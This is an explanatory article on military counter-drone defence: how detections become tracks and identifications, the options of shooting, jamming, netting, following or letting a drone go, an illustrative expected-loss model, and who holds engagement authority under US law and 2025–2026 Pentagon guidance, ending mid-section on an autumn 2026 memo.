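# Who decides how to respond to a detected drone: human and machine authority in military air defence

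## What happens between detecting a drone and responding to it?

Military air defence means finding aircraft and missiles that may threaten a place or a force, and stopping them where necessary. Drones, which fly without a pilot on board, take up a growing share of that work. Units find, follow and stop drones with a counter-drone system, which combines sensors, software, and weapons or jammers. Radars and cameras pick up an object, and software estimates where it is going and what it might be. Then a person, or in some systems the software, decides whether to shoot it down, disable it, follow it or leave it alone.

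The problem is fairly recent. Dominicus writes in *New Generation of Counter UAS Systems* that NATO's research organisation tried from 2010 to set up a group on defence against drones, but for years too few countries were willing to take part. That changed after combatants in eastern Ukraine and the Islamic State group in Iraq and Syria started flying small drones in the wars that began in 2014. Dominicus, an engineer at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, chaired the group that eventually formed.

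Armies have since described the job as a sequence of steps. The U.S. Army's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023), a manual for brigades and smaller units, lists them as detecting, identifying, deciding and engaging, with tracking alongside. Soldier Systems Daily's *US Army Publishes ATP 3-01.81, Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS) Operations* (2025) announced a newer edition. RUSI (2024), a British defence research institute, divides the sequence more finely, treating detection, classification and discrimination as separate topics.

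### One alert, step by step

In a hypothetical but ordinary peacetime case, a radar at the edge of an air base detects an object at 2:10 a.m. The object is three kilometres to the north, about 100 metres up, and moving towards the runway at 15 metres per second. If it keeps that speed, it will be overhead in 200 seconds, so any decision to stop it before it arrives must be made within that time.

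**Detection.** The radar gives a position and a time. In a June 2026 interview with the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, Brigadier General Matthew Ross, who directs the Pentagon's counter-drone task force (Joint Interagency Task Force 401), described a less precise sensor, a passive radar that watches for disturbances in radio signals already in the air. Its position estimate is still good enough to alert operators that something needs attention. Nobody on shift has decided anything yet, but somebody decided earlier how sensitive the radar should be. According to Dominicus, a sensitive radar misses few drones but raises many false alarms, so a second sensor, such as a camera or a laser scanner, has to examine each contact. A less sensitive setting might have produced no alert at ten past two.

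**Track.** A single position is not much use, so the software combines successive reports into a track, a running record of one object's position, speed, heading and estimated type. According to the U.S. Army manual, the track may appear on the operator's screen as a circle showing the estimated centre and the location error, as a line of bearing, or as a heat map. A line of bearing gives direction but no distance, so an operator who has only that cannot work out the 200 seconds. The operator's main job at this stage is to watch for breaks in the track, which may happen when a drone drops behind trees.

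The next step is **classification**, which means working out what kind of object has been detected, such as a bird, a balloon, a quadcopter or an attack drone. More sophisticated radars can count propellers and blades and measure how fast they turn, Dominicus writes, and image-recognition software can examine the camera picture. Such software typically returns a label with a confidence score, such as "quadcopter, 0.87". The score measures how well the data fit a category the software has learned. It does not show who is flying the quadcopter or why, so 0.87 does not mean an 87 per cent chance of an attack. The camera operator looks at the infrared picture and decides whether to agree with the label.

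**Identification.** Whose is it? The U.S. Army manual gives two ways of finding out. Procedural identification compares the track with the rules for that piece of sky: place, altitude, heading, time. Positive identification, the preferred method, relies on what sensors observe of the object itself, including its appearance, its radio emissions and any reply to an electronic "friend or foe" query. Software can do much of this comparing and return one of four answers: friendly, neutral, hostile or unknown. At the invented base there is no reply and no matching flight plan, so the answer is "unknown". It falls to a person to ring the control tower, the base's own drone team and the local police, because a contractor who forgot to file a plan produces exactly the same blank. (The vocabulary is a trap for anyone reading across sources. Dominicus uses "identification" for naming the exact model,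 which can be done perfectly without learning whose drone it is.)

A **hostile declaration** is the formal judgement that a track may be treated as a threat under the rules of engagement, the orders that state when, against what and by whose permission force may be used. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's standing rules for American forces, a unit commander always keeps the right to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Sensors can measure a drone's approach, but a person infers intent from that approach, the time of day, any visible payload and what has happened at the base before.

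Crews in the field receive a summary of some of these rules as a weapon control status. The U.S. Army manual lists three statuses. Under "weapons free", a crew may engage any drone that it has not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may engage only drones identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", it may fire only in self-defence or on a proper order from above. A crew may therefore engage an unknown drone under "weapons free" but not under "weapons tight", even if the radar data and the label on the screen are the same. Whoever set the status made a large part of the decision, perhaps hours before the drone took off.

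The manual divides the choice of response into two decisions, whether to engage and by what method. A defender can stop the drone, track it with a sensor to learn where it goes and who is flying it, or let it go and return to other work. Stopping a drone by physically destroying it is called a hard kill, while stopping it by jamming, deceiving or taking over its electronics is called a soft kill.

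The help that software gives depends on its age. When Dominicus wrote in 2021, most systems offered a flat map and sometimes a warning sound. His group wanted the next generation to provide at least a continuously updated, ranked list of threats, and preferably advice on which weapon or jammer to use against each drone. He also thought a decision-maker should answer questions that a ranking doesn't cover, including what will probably happen if nobody intervenes, whether more drones are in the air undetected, and what the intervention would put at risk.

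If the order is to jam, an operator switches on the jammer. Under the U.S. Army manual, crews keep jamming until the drone is inoperable. If the order is to shoot, a modern gun may aim using radar while a person gives permission to fire. Other sensors keep tracking the drone throughout, in case the first attempt fails. A jammed drone may land or fly home, but it may also crash on someone.

If the drone's track disappears from the screen after the response, somebody has to go and look, because the drone may have been destroyed, landed, or dropped below the radar's view. Under the manual, soldiers should first inspect wreckage from a safe distance and call bomb disposal if they suspect explosives. Investigators can also use the system's log to reconstruct what the operators knew and when.

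The hypothetical drone might also turn back at the fence and leave without anyone firing at it. Ross described a real case from the 24 hours before his interview, in which a team at an American military installation located a drone's control station and apprehended the person flying it.

### The people

The chain has at least four human positions, though one person may fill several at a small site. A sensor operator watches the radar or camera. A weapon operator works the gun, jammer or interceptor drone (a drone that rams, nets or follows another). A commander above them holds engagement authority, the power to order or permit force against a track. A national authority above the commander sets the limits.

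In the systems Dominicus surveyed, a radar operator handed each contact to a camera operator. The two either chose a response themselves or referred the decision to a superior, and often another person operated the weapon. He thought this arrangement was workable for an event lasting days, such as a G20 summit, but impossible for guarding an air base all year round. Much of the argument for automation starts with the difficulty of staffing every shift, including nights, and would apply even if drones were slow enough to give everyone plenty of time.

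According to the U.S. Army manual, placing engagement authority at a lower level of command allows a faster response but increases the risk of shooting down friendly drones. A battalion or company often knows less about friendly air traffic than the brigade above it, because not every unit has the software that displays that traffic.

In the United States, the Secretary of Defense (now styled Secretary of War) approves the standing rules, and commanders at every level write their own rules to fit within them. For bases inside the country, the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, a fact sheet on guidance signed in December 2025, leaves commanders wide discretion and states that the department deliberately avoided overly prescriptive criteria for engagement. In practice, the person Ross described as "sitting in the operations center" has to recognise an incursion and make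 a determination about it. Clear guidance from above helps, but that person still has to work out whether the object on the screen is a hobbyist's drone.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe how much of this a machine does by itself. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement before the system can use force. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds without approval while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system proceeds and no person can intervene in time.

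People often apply one of these phrases to a whole weapon, even though human control can differ from one part to another. At ten past two, the base could easily be running all three arrangements at once. Its radar software discards hundreds of contacts a night as birds and rain, and nobody reviews them as they go, so the human is out of the loop for that filtering. The camera turns to each remaining contact automatically while an operator watches and can redirect it, so the human is on the loop. The gun will not fire until the commander approves the shot, so the human is in the loop. An official description of the base would probably mention only the gun. Yet if the filter wrongly discards a drone as a bird, the commander never gets to decide whether to fire at it.

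Control can also pass from a person to software within one engagement. Ross described the Bumblebee, a small interceptor drone with automatic target recognition. A person can choose the target and launch the interceptor, and its software may then carry out the final attack.

Faster drones leave less time to respond. The base had 200 seconds in the invented quadcopter example. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems* (2026), a trade-press account of the task force's handbook, lists medium-sized drones as flying at up to 140 miles per hour, or about 63 metres per second. This class includes the Iranian Shahed-136, a one-way attack drone, which carries an explosive and is destroyed when it hits its target. At 140 miles per hour, a drone covers three kilometres in 48 seconds. A supervisor who needs a minute to check a track and press "stop" is nominally on the loop but can't intervene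 in time.

Dominicus argued for removing the approval step by moving from in the loop to on the loop, and for considering full autonomy where the means of stopping the drone is low-risk or the threat is high. He reasoned partly that the target is an inanimate object. This is a fair point about the drone, but it is weaker when applied to whatever is beneath it, and he accepts that firm rules must apply wherever the response could hurt people or disrupt civilian life. The task force's 2026 handbook is more cautious about the software. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, its approach is for artificial intelligence to sort, correlate and flag sensor data but not decide what to engage, although autonomy is expected to have wider latitude in combat than over home territory.

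### Why small drones are harder than aircraft

None of these steps is new, as air defence crews have tracked and identified aircraft for decades. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre (2021), a NATO-accredited research body in Germany, notes that most existing air defences can detect and engage large drones because they look like any other aircraft on radar. The difficulties begin with small drones, roughly those below the U.S. Army's limit of 55 pounds (25 kilograms) for that category.

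Small drones typically fly at 100 to 500 feet and 20 to 45 miles per hour, according to the handbook. At that height, trees and buildings can hide them until they are close. Their slow speed also makes them hard to detect, because radars built to find aircraft commonly filter out slow echoes to keep the screen readable. If operators relax that filter, the radar also picks up birds, which far outnumber small drones, return similar echoes and move in similar ways. Suppose 500 birds and one drone cross the radar's view in a night. If the software mistakes just one bird in a hundred for a drone, the operator gets five false alarms for the one real drone.

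An airliner carries a transponder, a radio device that broadcasts its identity and position. Many small drones, including friendly ones, have no such device. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre suggested that the law could require drones to broadcast an identifying signal, so that defenders could class any drone without one as potentially hostile. This would reduce the number of unidentified drones, but defenders would still have to work out whether a silent drone was a threat or belonged to a careless owner.

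Small drones are also cheap enough for their operators to lose. Dominicus points out that someone whose reconnaissance drone is shot down will launch another, while the defender may have spent an expensive missile. In 2017 a Patriot missile, built for far more serious targets, was fired at a quadcopter. Low prices also let attackers send many drones, which overwhelm air defence operators as well as their equipment. An operator who can handle one track well in 200 seconds may not be able to handle ten well in that time.

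The hardest part of identifying a drone is establishing whose it is. A bomber belongs to a state, usually an obvious one, but the same shop-bought quadcopter may belong to a photographer, a smuggler, a foreign intelligence service or a nearby infantry company, and even a perfect picture of it will not show which. In December 2023, unidentified drones appeared on and off for 17 days over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' retelling of the handbook's account, the base had to move its F-22 fighters elsewhere before officials could determine what was flying, who was flying it, and why.

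## What are the choices besides shooting it down?

Moving the F-22s out of Langley was a response to the drones that didn't require aiming anything at them. A defender tracking a drone can destroy it, jam it, take over its controls, catch it in a net, follow it, or let it leave and keep a record. Crews can also combine these responses, for example by jamming a drone and then following it home. The responses differ in how long they take and how they can fail.

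### Destruction

Destroying a drone ends the threat at once. When a drone carrying explosives is about to strike, few other responses make sense. Shooting it down requires a weapon within range, a safe direction to fire in, and somebody with engagement authority.

Deutsche Wirtschaftsnachrichten's *Drohnenabwehr ohne Kollateralschäden* notes that missiles are a costly way to shoot down drones, and manufacturers have responded with cheaper interceptors. Business Standard's *Power arcade* (2026), a survey of current equipment, includes the Ukrainian P1-Sun, an interceptor drone that has reportedly brought down Shahed-type attack drones, and the portable Blaze, which the French armed forces ordered in June. Airbus makes a larger interceptor that launches small missiles. According to the company's *Bird of Prey* (2026), it found and classified a medium-sized one-way attack drone in a demonstration,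 then fired a missile at it. Depending on a setting, the interceptor either fires only with the operator's permission (human in the loop) or fires unless the operator stops it (human on the loop).

A shot at a drone may miss, and a hit sends wreckage to the ground. These risks are the main argument of Sven Steingräber, a former naval officer who co-founded ARGUS Interception, a German company that sells nets as the alternative. In *Abwehr von Drohnen ohne Kollateralschäden*, an interview the company published, he warns that wreckage and spent ammunition can fall on bystanders in built-up areas. He adds that a shot destroys the drone completely and rules out a forensic examination. This is overstated, since investigators regularly identify drones from wreckage, but an intact memory chip is more useful to them than a burnt one.

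### Jamming and takeover

Jamming drowns out the radio link between a drone and its pilot. In a takeover, the defender's equipment imitates the pilot's controller and sends the drone commands. In either case the pilot loses contact. According to D-Fend Solutions' *EnforceAir Capabilities & Benefits Across the Rogue Drone Incident Lifecycle*, a vendor's brochure, the drone then flies back to its take-off point or carries out whatever fail-safe was set before the flight. The defender decides when to trigger a response that the drone's owner has already chosen. A careless hobbyist's drone will probably return home, but somebody planning an attack could choose a more dangerous setting.

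Jamming has little effect on a drone with no radio link. Russian forces increasingly steer drones through a long optical fibre that unspools behind them, and CZ Defence's *Drone hunters from Hamburg* describes conventional jammers as virtually useless against these drones. A drone flying a pre-programmed route doesn't need a link to a pilot either, although interference with satellite navigation may still send it off course. Thiessen (2022), in a thesis for the U.S. Naval Postgraduate School, also found that many counter-drone systems relied on expensive, bulky and power-hungry electronic attack equipment, and proposed mounting the electronics on airborne patrols instead.

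Jamming is nevertheless attractive near people because nobody fires anything. It can also help with identification. If a jammed drone turns round and heads for its take-off point, a defender who keeps tracking it may find the pilot there. A drone that carries straight on may have no radio link, but the defender can't rule out that the jammer failed to reach it.

### Capture by net

A net stops the drone and keeps it intact. The German A1-Falke is an interceptor drone that fires a net over its target, then carries the captured drone away beneath it. It was developed in a three-year project led by Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg. *Successful field trial*, from the German air traffic control company DFS, puts the federal funding at 2.1 million euros and describes Hamburg Airport as the testing ground. *Falcon now a product after end of project phase*, from Hamburg Business, describes a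 research drone with six propellers that could reach 120 kilometres per hour, which ARGUS Interception later turned into a product.

That speed is about 33 metres per second, a little over twice the speed of the hypothetical quadcopter that the air base detected three kilometres away. If the base launched such an interceptor immediately, and it flew at full speed from the start, it would meet the quadcopter after 62 seconds, about 2.1 kilometres out. If the crew took 90 seconds to decide, the interceptor would meet it about 1.1 kilometres out. So the crew has time to think before launching against a small drone. A Shahed-type drone, at 63 metres per second, would outrun the interceptor in a chase.

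In *Catching the unknown*, Urbancik (2026) describes watching a demonstration near Hamburg on 28 May 2026. The companies flew a target drone across a training ground and sent up an A1-Falke interceptor, which caught it in a net. Ground radars found the target and passed on its position, then a smaller radar on the interceptor took over the tracking. The interceptor carries a second net in case the first misses.

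Accounts of the A1-Falke differ on how much a person does before the net goes out:

- Urbancik describes a drone piloted from the ground with help from artificial intelligence.
- In Steingräber's interview, an operator selects the target on a monitor and the interceptor flies there automatically.
- Deutsche Wirtschaftsnachrichten has it taking off by itself when a sensor raises an alarm.

The sources do agree that a person decides whether to launch the net. Urbancik says people make the final decisions, CZ Defence mentions a person's permission to launch the net, and Steingräber calls the arrangement human in the loop while adding that the company could automate the whole process. The earlier steps still matter because an automatic take-off puts a second aircraft into the air, perhaps beside a runway, before anyone has decided that the detected drone warrants a response.

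Germany is now buying net drones on a large scale. BAAINBw (2026), the armed forces' procurement office, announced that it had signed a contract on 15 October, with the first deliveries due in 2027. A day earlier, hartpunkt's *Netzwerferdrohnensysteme* (2026) had reported plans for a seven-year framework agreement with ARGUS Interception worth more than 1.1 billion euros. The procurement office says the interception begins only after an operator releases it. The drone can pursue its target or wait at a chosen defence line for a fast one to arrive, which partly solves the speed problem. Volksstimme's *Bundespolizei setzt auf Abfangdrohnen aus Niedersachsen* reports that the Federal Police have also adopted the A1-Falke.

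An article in CZ Defence that quotes Steingräber gives the net drone a success rate of over 95 per cent, which is best treated as a seller's figure. One catch in front of invited journalists proves that the mechanism works, but is little evidence of how it would perform on a windy night or against a target that dodges. According to dpa-AFX's *Netzwerferdrohnen sollen Kasernen schützen*, the German defence ministry calls net drones a proven measure for protecting its sites and considers them suitable for towns because they create no flying debris.

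Other developers leave less to the operator. University of Würzburg's *Drones for Civil Security* (2025) describes net-carrying interceptors that operate entirely autonomously. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Capturing Rogue Drones* (2025), a person presses a start button when, for example, an airport's sensors report an intruder. A laser scanner then finds the object, while a camera and image-recognition software check that it isn't a bird. This check establishes that the object is a drone, but not whose it is.

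The Würzburg team first planned to use several cooperating drones but switched to a single larger one after talking to the police. Engineers elsewhere have continued to use groups. Sandia National Laboratories' *Identify, track, capture* describes an indoor test in which four drones, each carrying one corner of a net, trapped a flying target. The American company Fortem ran a live test of five interceptors against five drones on pre-programmed attack missions. Its software planned and coordinated all five captures "with no human involvement", according to Unmanned Airspace's *Fortem completes autonomous drone swarm intercept*. But people had set up the test and knew that every incoming drone was a target, so identification, the hardest step over a real base, was settled before take-off. Business Standard reports that the Pentagon bought the same model of interceptor early this year.

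Nets have limits that a demonstration with a harmless target will not show. If the intruder carries explosives, a successful catch leaves a bomb hanging under the interceptor, and someone must decide in advance where to put it down. An interceptor with two nets can make at most two attempts before reloading, so catching ten intruders without reloading takes at least five interceptors, even if every net hits.

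### Following

Following the drone can lead the defender to its pilot. It also lets the defender wait until the drone is over ground where debris would do little harm, or until its battery runs out. This requires a sensor that can keep tracking the drone or a second aircraft that can keep up with it.

Finding the pilot is perhaps the best reason to follow a small drone. Suppose a quadcopter is over the base with 20 minutes of battery left and flies at 15 metres per second. If its owner wants it back, it will land within 18 kilometres. A circle of that radius covers about 1,000 square kilometres, which no patrol can search in 20 minutes, but a drone following the quadcopter could lead the patrol to the landing place. Steingräber says his interceptor can pursue a drone to learn about its intentions or its pilot before anyone releases the net. For their master's thesis at Lund University, *Design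 of an Autonomous UAV Tracking System*, Tollebäck and Persson (2026) equipped a drone with a camera so that it could find an unknown drone and follow it for closer inspection.

Keeping up is harder than meeting once. Shishika, Sherman and Paley (2017), in *Competing Swarms of Autonomous Vehicles*, worked out the condition for a simplified case in which the intruder flies straight at constant speed. In their mathematics, a guardian drone "captures" the intruder by getting close and staying within sensing range from then on. They combine the relevant quantities into one number:

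Γ = 2*u*(*a* + *b*) / *v*²

Here *u* is the guardian's greatest acceleration, *a* is the range at which it can sense another drone, *b* is the distance at which it starts the pursuit, and *v* is the intruder's speed. A guardian that starts from a standstill can succeed only if Γ is greater than 1, because it has to reach the intruder's speed while it can still sense the intruder. It has from when the intruder comes within distance *b* until the intruder has flown past and is distance *a* beyond.

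With a sensing range of 100 metres and a starting distance of 50 metres, the guardian must accelerate at more than 0.75 metres per second squared for an intruder flying at 15 metres per second, which is gentle. For an intruder at 63 metres per second, it needs more than 13 metres per second squared, a stronger acceleration than free fall, because the required acceleration rises with the square of the intruder's speed. Guardians that are already moving and alert one another when they see something can do better than this, at least in Shishika and colleagues' simulations.

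#### Waiting for the battery to run out

An intruder with 40 minutes of battery, flying at 15 metres per second, can cover 36 kilometres. A follower that can fly for 30 minutes, and spends five going out and five coming back, has 20 minutes on station. (These endurance figures are illustrative.) Two followers in relay can cover the intruder's full 40 minutes only if the second arrives exactly as the first leaves. If they overlap for two minutes so that the second crew can make sure it has the right drone, they cover only 38 minutes, so a careful base would keep a third follower ready.

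The five-minute journeys also assume that the intruder stays nearby. If it flies directly away, a follower that starts beside it at the base and must return at the same speed has to turn back after 15 minutes, at 13.5 kilometres. Even if the crew lets the follower land away from the base, it will reach only 27 kilometres, nine short of the intruder's limit. A second launch site, or help from police along the route, would help more than a slightly better battery. But the intruder has already used part of its charge by the time the radar finds it, which shortens the wait.

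If defenders wait, a shop-bought drone low on battery will often land or fly home by itself, but it may come down on a road.

Following a fuelled one-way attack drone until its tank is empty won't usually prevent an attack. The drone doesn't need fuel for a return journey, and a sensible attacker loads more than enough to reach the target. A small follower also couldn't keep up the chase for long enough. If the drone carried fuel for 1,000 kilometres (again an illustrative figure) and flew at 63 metres per second, it would stay up for about 4.4 hours. Covering that in 20-minute shifts would take 14 followers, each able to fly at the drone's speed and each starting from a different place along its route. A fighter aircraft can follow for longer, and its crew may use the time to choose where to shoot, but they can't expect the drone to run out of fuel before it reaches the target. A drone that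 loses its way, through a fault or because someone has disrupted its navigation, may wander until its fuel runs out, but it still carries its explosive to wherever it falls.

### Letting it go and keeping the record

The defender can also leave the drone alone and record its track, images and radio signals. This adds no risk to anything below, and it suits a drone that is probably harmless or already leaving. The recordings may help the police find the owner, and the base can compare them with new ones if the drone returns.

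Urbancik reports that German air traffic control counted 37 drone sightings in the first three months of 2026, and that in most cases investigators had too little evidence to tell whether the person flying was a hobbyist or someone hostile. Steingräber, who is selling a remedy, points out that defenders typically call the police, who arrive after the drone has left.

Letting a drone leave also lets it take its footage. A drone that has filmed a gate, a supply route and the guards' routine has completed a reconnaissance mission without attacking anything. If it transmits live video, shooting it down on the way out won't keep that footage from the enemy.

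### An illustrative calculation

When a drone is over a town and fields lie ahead, a commander can shoot it down now, follow it and shoot it down later, or let it go. Romania and Belgium have both faced this kind of choice. A small model with invented numbers shows what the decision depends on. Only the relative size of the numbers matters.

Let a successful attack cost 100, debris over the town 20, and debris over fields 1. Let *p* be the chance that the drone will attack. If it does mean to attack, there is a 0.3 chance that it strikes before it reaches the fields. The expected harm of each response is the cost of every outcome multiplied by its chance, added up:

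- Letting it go costs 100*p*.
- Shooting now costs 20, whatever the drone was going to do.
- Following and then shooting costs 0.3 × 100*p* + 1, or 30*p* + 1.

(The last line adds the 1 for debris even when the drone has struck first. Removing that small inaccuracy barely changes the results.)

| Chance of attack, *p* | Let it go | Shoot now | Follow, then shoot | Follow, if an attacker always strikes before the fields |
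|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 20 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 20 | 4 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 20 | 16 | 51 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 20 | 25 | 81 |

Following the drone and shooting it down at once have the same expected loss when 30*p* + 1 = 20, which gives a *p* of about 0.63. Above that, the commander should shoot at once. Following is better from there down to about 0.014, below which an attack is so unlikely that it isn't worth dropping debris even in a field. Even when an attack is as likely as not, the commander does better by waiting, because the wait removes 70 per cent of the danger from an attack and adds a loss of only 1.

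If 0.3 becomes 1, an attacking drone always strikes before it reaches the fields. The expected loss from following a drone is then 100*p* + 1, which is always one more than from letting it go, so following is never the best choice. The threshold for shooting drops from 0.63 to 0.2. At a *p* of 0.3, the best choice switches from following to shooting, even though nobody has learnt anything new about the drone's intentions. Fast attacks put so much pressure on human approval because they reduce the time available.

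The ground below the drone matters just as much, so a policy that suits a radar station on a moor could be reckless at a barracks in a city. If the drone is already over fields, the loss from shooting now is 1, and shooting is better than letting the drone go whenever *p* exceeds 0.01.

None of this gives a value for *p*. The commander has to estimate it, because the software's confidence score is not a substitute. Two experienced officers' estimates could easily differ by more than the gap between 0.2 and 0.63.

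### What the model leaves out

**Missed shots** change the expected losses but not the thresholds if the weapon hits half the time in either place and a miss does no harm, because a miss then has the same result as letting the drone go. Misses do alter the choice if the weapon is more accurate in one place than in the other, if stray rounds land on houses, or if firing early leaves time for a second attempt. A net drone that caught its target 95 per cent of the time, without debris and as promptly as a gun, would have an expected loss of only 5*p* and beat every other response whenever *p* was above zero. In this model, it would still beat following and then shooting if its success rate were 70 per cent, which is a reason to want independent tests.

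A commander who captures a drone intact or follows it to its pilot also gains evidence that may prevent later flights. The model leaves out this benefit because it covers only the current flight.

An **adversary also learns from the response**. Someone who sends a cheap drone at a base can find out how far away the defenders notice it, how long they take to react and which weapon they use. dpa-AFX reports that the German ministry refused to say how many net drones it was buying, on the ground that others could infer sensitive information from the figure. A live interception may reveal more than a purchase order. Worse, an attacker who discovers that the defenders always wait for open fields can pick a target in the town, so the policy based on the 0.3 would itself push that figure towards 1.

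**Escalation between states** is harder to assess. Steingräber argues in Deutsche Wirtschaftsnachrichten that shooting down a drone near an airport quickly becomes national news, while catching one in a net stays a local story, so capture limits escalation. That seems plausible for a hobbyist's quadcopter. But if the drone belongs to a foreign intelligence service, the government now holds it intact, along with any evidence it contains, and may find it harder to say nothing than if the drone had fallen into the sea.

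Each response also sets a **precedent**, because it shapes what the next operator expects. Shishika and colleagues model this kind of reasoning in their game by penalising the intruding side for every vehicle it loses. If the penalty exceeds the value of getting through, as it might for a crewed reconnaissance aircraft, the intruders come only when they are unlikely to be caught. A small penalty hardly discourages them. Losing a shop-bought drone is a small penalty, so shooting one down or netting it may deter very little unless the defender can also find the person who sent it.

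## Who has the authority to order a response?

A real commander can choose only from the responses that the law and higher commanders allow, whereas the commander in the calculation above could choose freely between shooting the drone down, following it and letting it go. For example, soldiers are allowed to shoot down a quadcopter over a trench, but a police officer might not be allowed to stop the same model over a stadium.

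### One quadcopter in three places

Suppose the quadcopter is a shop-bought model with a camera and no explosive.

In armed conflict, the law of war allows soldiers to attack military objectives without waiting for a hostile act, and an enemy's reconnaissance drone is a military objective even when it is unarmed. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's standing rules, American units may engage a force on sight once a competent authority has declared it hostile. They must still take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and they may not fire if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A crew might therefore be allowed to shoot down a drone over an empty field but have to hold fire while it is over a market.

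At a US base on home soil in peacetime, there is no declared enemy, and a detected quadcopter probably belongs to a civilian. US law treats it as an aircraft, so destroying it would ordinarily be a federal crime. Jamming it can break radio law, and listening in on its control link can break wiretap law. Unless the drone is attacking someone, the base commander needs a statute that lifts these prohibitions.

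**Police** are subject to the same prohibitions, and until recently American police had no statute of their own exempting them. *Navigating the SAFER SKIES Act*, by the security consultancy Guidepost Solutions, says police and site owners could detect and watch a drone but not stop it because of federal pre-emption (national law overriding local law), wiretap laws and aircraft protection statutes.

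| Setting | Source of the power to use force | What the defender must establish | Who may permit force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict | Law of war and rules of engagement | The drone is a lawful target, and civilian harm would not be excessive | The commander who holds engagement authority |
| U.S. base in peacetime | Section 130i of title 10, U.S. Code | The drone threatens a "covered" facility or asset | The base commander, under local procedures |
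| U.S. state and local policing | Safer Skies Act and its interim rule | The drone is a credible threat to people or a protected site | A certified police or prison agency with a filed plan |

### How authority reaches the crew

In a military force, engagement authority starts at the top and is delegated down the chain of command. Each commander can keep it or pass it on with conditions. A lower commander may add restrictions but may not remove those imposed from above.

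In an invented case, a regional air defence commander lets brigades engage small drones below 1,000 feet and keeps every decision about larger aircraft. One brigade launches its own drones from a farm, so its commander keeps the authority within two kilometres of the farm and gives it to individual crews everywhere else. A crew beside the farm has to radio for permission to shoot at a quadcopter that a crew three kilometres away could engage at once.

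Self-defence does not depend on this delegation. If a quadcopter carrying a grenade descends towards a crew, the crew may fire without asking permission. A quadcopter that hovers 600 metres away with a camera is a harder case. On a front line it may be directing artillery, and a crew could reasonably treat it as the beginning of an attack. Over Virginia, where there is no enemy artillery to direct, the same hovering is much weaker evidence of hostile intent.

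Between these extremes, the three weapon control statuses work out differently for one unidentified quadcopter:

- **Weapons hold.** The brigade expects twelve of its own drones back within the hour, and several have no device that answers a friend-or-foe query. The crew may track the quadcopter, report it and aim at it, but has to wait for an attack or a proper order before firing.
- **Weapons tight.** The crew zooms in with the camera and sees a munition of a type that only the enemy uses, or headquarters calls to say that the drone took off from behind enemy lines. Once the drone counts as hostile under the rules in force, the crew may engage it.
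- **Weapons free.** The brigade has grounded its own drones. The crew asks whether anything positively identifies the quadcopter as friendly, finds nothing, and may shoot.

Read literally, "weapons free" covers a drone that belongs to a farmer or a journalist. The status does not override the law of war, so a crew that has recognised a civilian's harmless drone may not attack it, but a crew that has not identified the drone may be able to fire. Watching the drone on camera for another ten seconds can therefore remove the crew's permission to shoot, which is a reason for commanders to use the status sparingly where civilians fly drones.

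### American bases at home

Congress passed section 130i in 2016. It lets the Secretary of Defense authorise personnel to track a drone, warn its operator, disrupt it, take control of it, confiscate it or use reasonable force to destroy it, despite several of the criminal laws that would otherwise apply. The power covers only threats to a "covered facility or asset", which means a site or asset in the United States that serves a listed mission. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon expands counter-drone authorities beyond 'fence line'* includes nuclear deterrence, missile defence, special operations and testing among its examples of these missions. Two neighbouring bases could therefore have different powers against the same drone if only one of them serves a listed mission.

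Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on 8 December 2025 that replaced about ten older ones. Brigadier General Ross, the task force director, told the Combating Terrorism Center that base commanders' authority to counter drones had been unclear before the memorandum. The memorandum changes how commanders use section 130i, although it can't amend the section itself.

Its best-known change was to the rule that, according to Breaking Defense, had let commanders engage a drone only within the installation's fence line. If the fence stands 500 metres from the runway, the hypothetical quadcopter crosses that distance in 33 seconds and a Shahed-type drone in 8. A radar that gave the base 200 seconds of warning of the quadcopter was not much help if the commander had to wait for the first 167 before engaging it. Ross compared the older approach to defending a castle from inside its walls,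 and wanted sensors further out to "increase our decision space".

Commanders may now act beyond the fence, though the guidance doesn't specify a distance. An Army spokesperson told Breaking Defense that they should coordinate anything they do on the far side of it.

The memorandum also counts unauthorised surveillance of a designated facility as a threat. Almost every shop-bought drone carries a camera, and a defender usually can't tell from the ground whether it is recording. Ross went further, saying that unauthorised drone flights are a surveillance threat even before they cross the perimeter (quoted in Smith, 2026, *DOW Task Force Issues Updated Counter-UAS Guidance for Homeland Installations*). On that reading, the commander no longer has to suspect an attack before responding. The calculation in the previous section assigned no loss to letting a harmless camera drone go, but a commander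 who counts its footage as a loss will intervene sooner.

MeriTalk's *Pentagon Task Force Issues New Counter-Drone Playbook* reports that commanders may decide what is a threat from the "totality of circumstances". American courts use this phrase for weighing all the facts together instead of working through a checklist. A quadcopter beside the fence on a Saturday afternoon, with a public park next door, probably belongs to a hobbyist. If one hovers over the fuel store at 2 a.m. for the third night running, no single fact proves bad intent, but together the facts may justify stopping it.

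The department's fact sheet cites trust in the commander and flexibility as reasons for leaving the engagement criteria loose. The Department of War also asks commanders for an "unpredictable defensive posture". Unpredictability may be the stronger reason, since an attacker who knows the exact criteria can stay just short of meeting them. The fact sheet reduces the policy zones to two and allows every kind of countermeasure to be considered. Ross said that defenders in the homeland had long used only methods without physical force, which work well against commercial drones but less well against modified ones.

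Smith reports that the heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force departments can now decide which facilities are covered and can delegate that decision to their service chiefs. MeriTalk adds that trained and certified contractors may operate counter-drone systems under certain conditions. Each base commander had 60 days to write local procedures, so any detailed criteria are probably in those procedures.

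Commanders would have occasion to use these powers. According to Breaking Defense, the military reported 230 drone incursions over its installations between September 2023 and September 2024, and about 420 over roughly the same period a year later, or a little more than one a day across the country. An individual commander may still face the decision rarely and get little practice at it.

### The memo of autumn 2026

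Hegseth issued another counter-drone memo on 28 September 2026 and a corrected copy on 5 November. Its language about taking down barriers "so our warfighters can take down drones" (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*) could easily give the impression that he had widened the power to fire.

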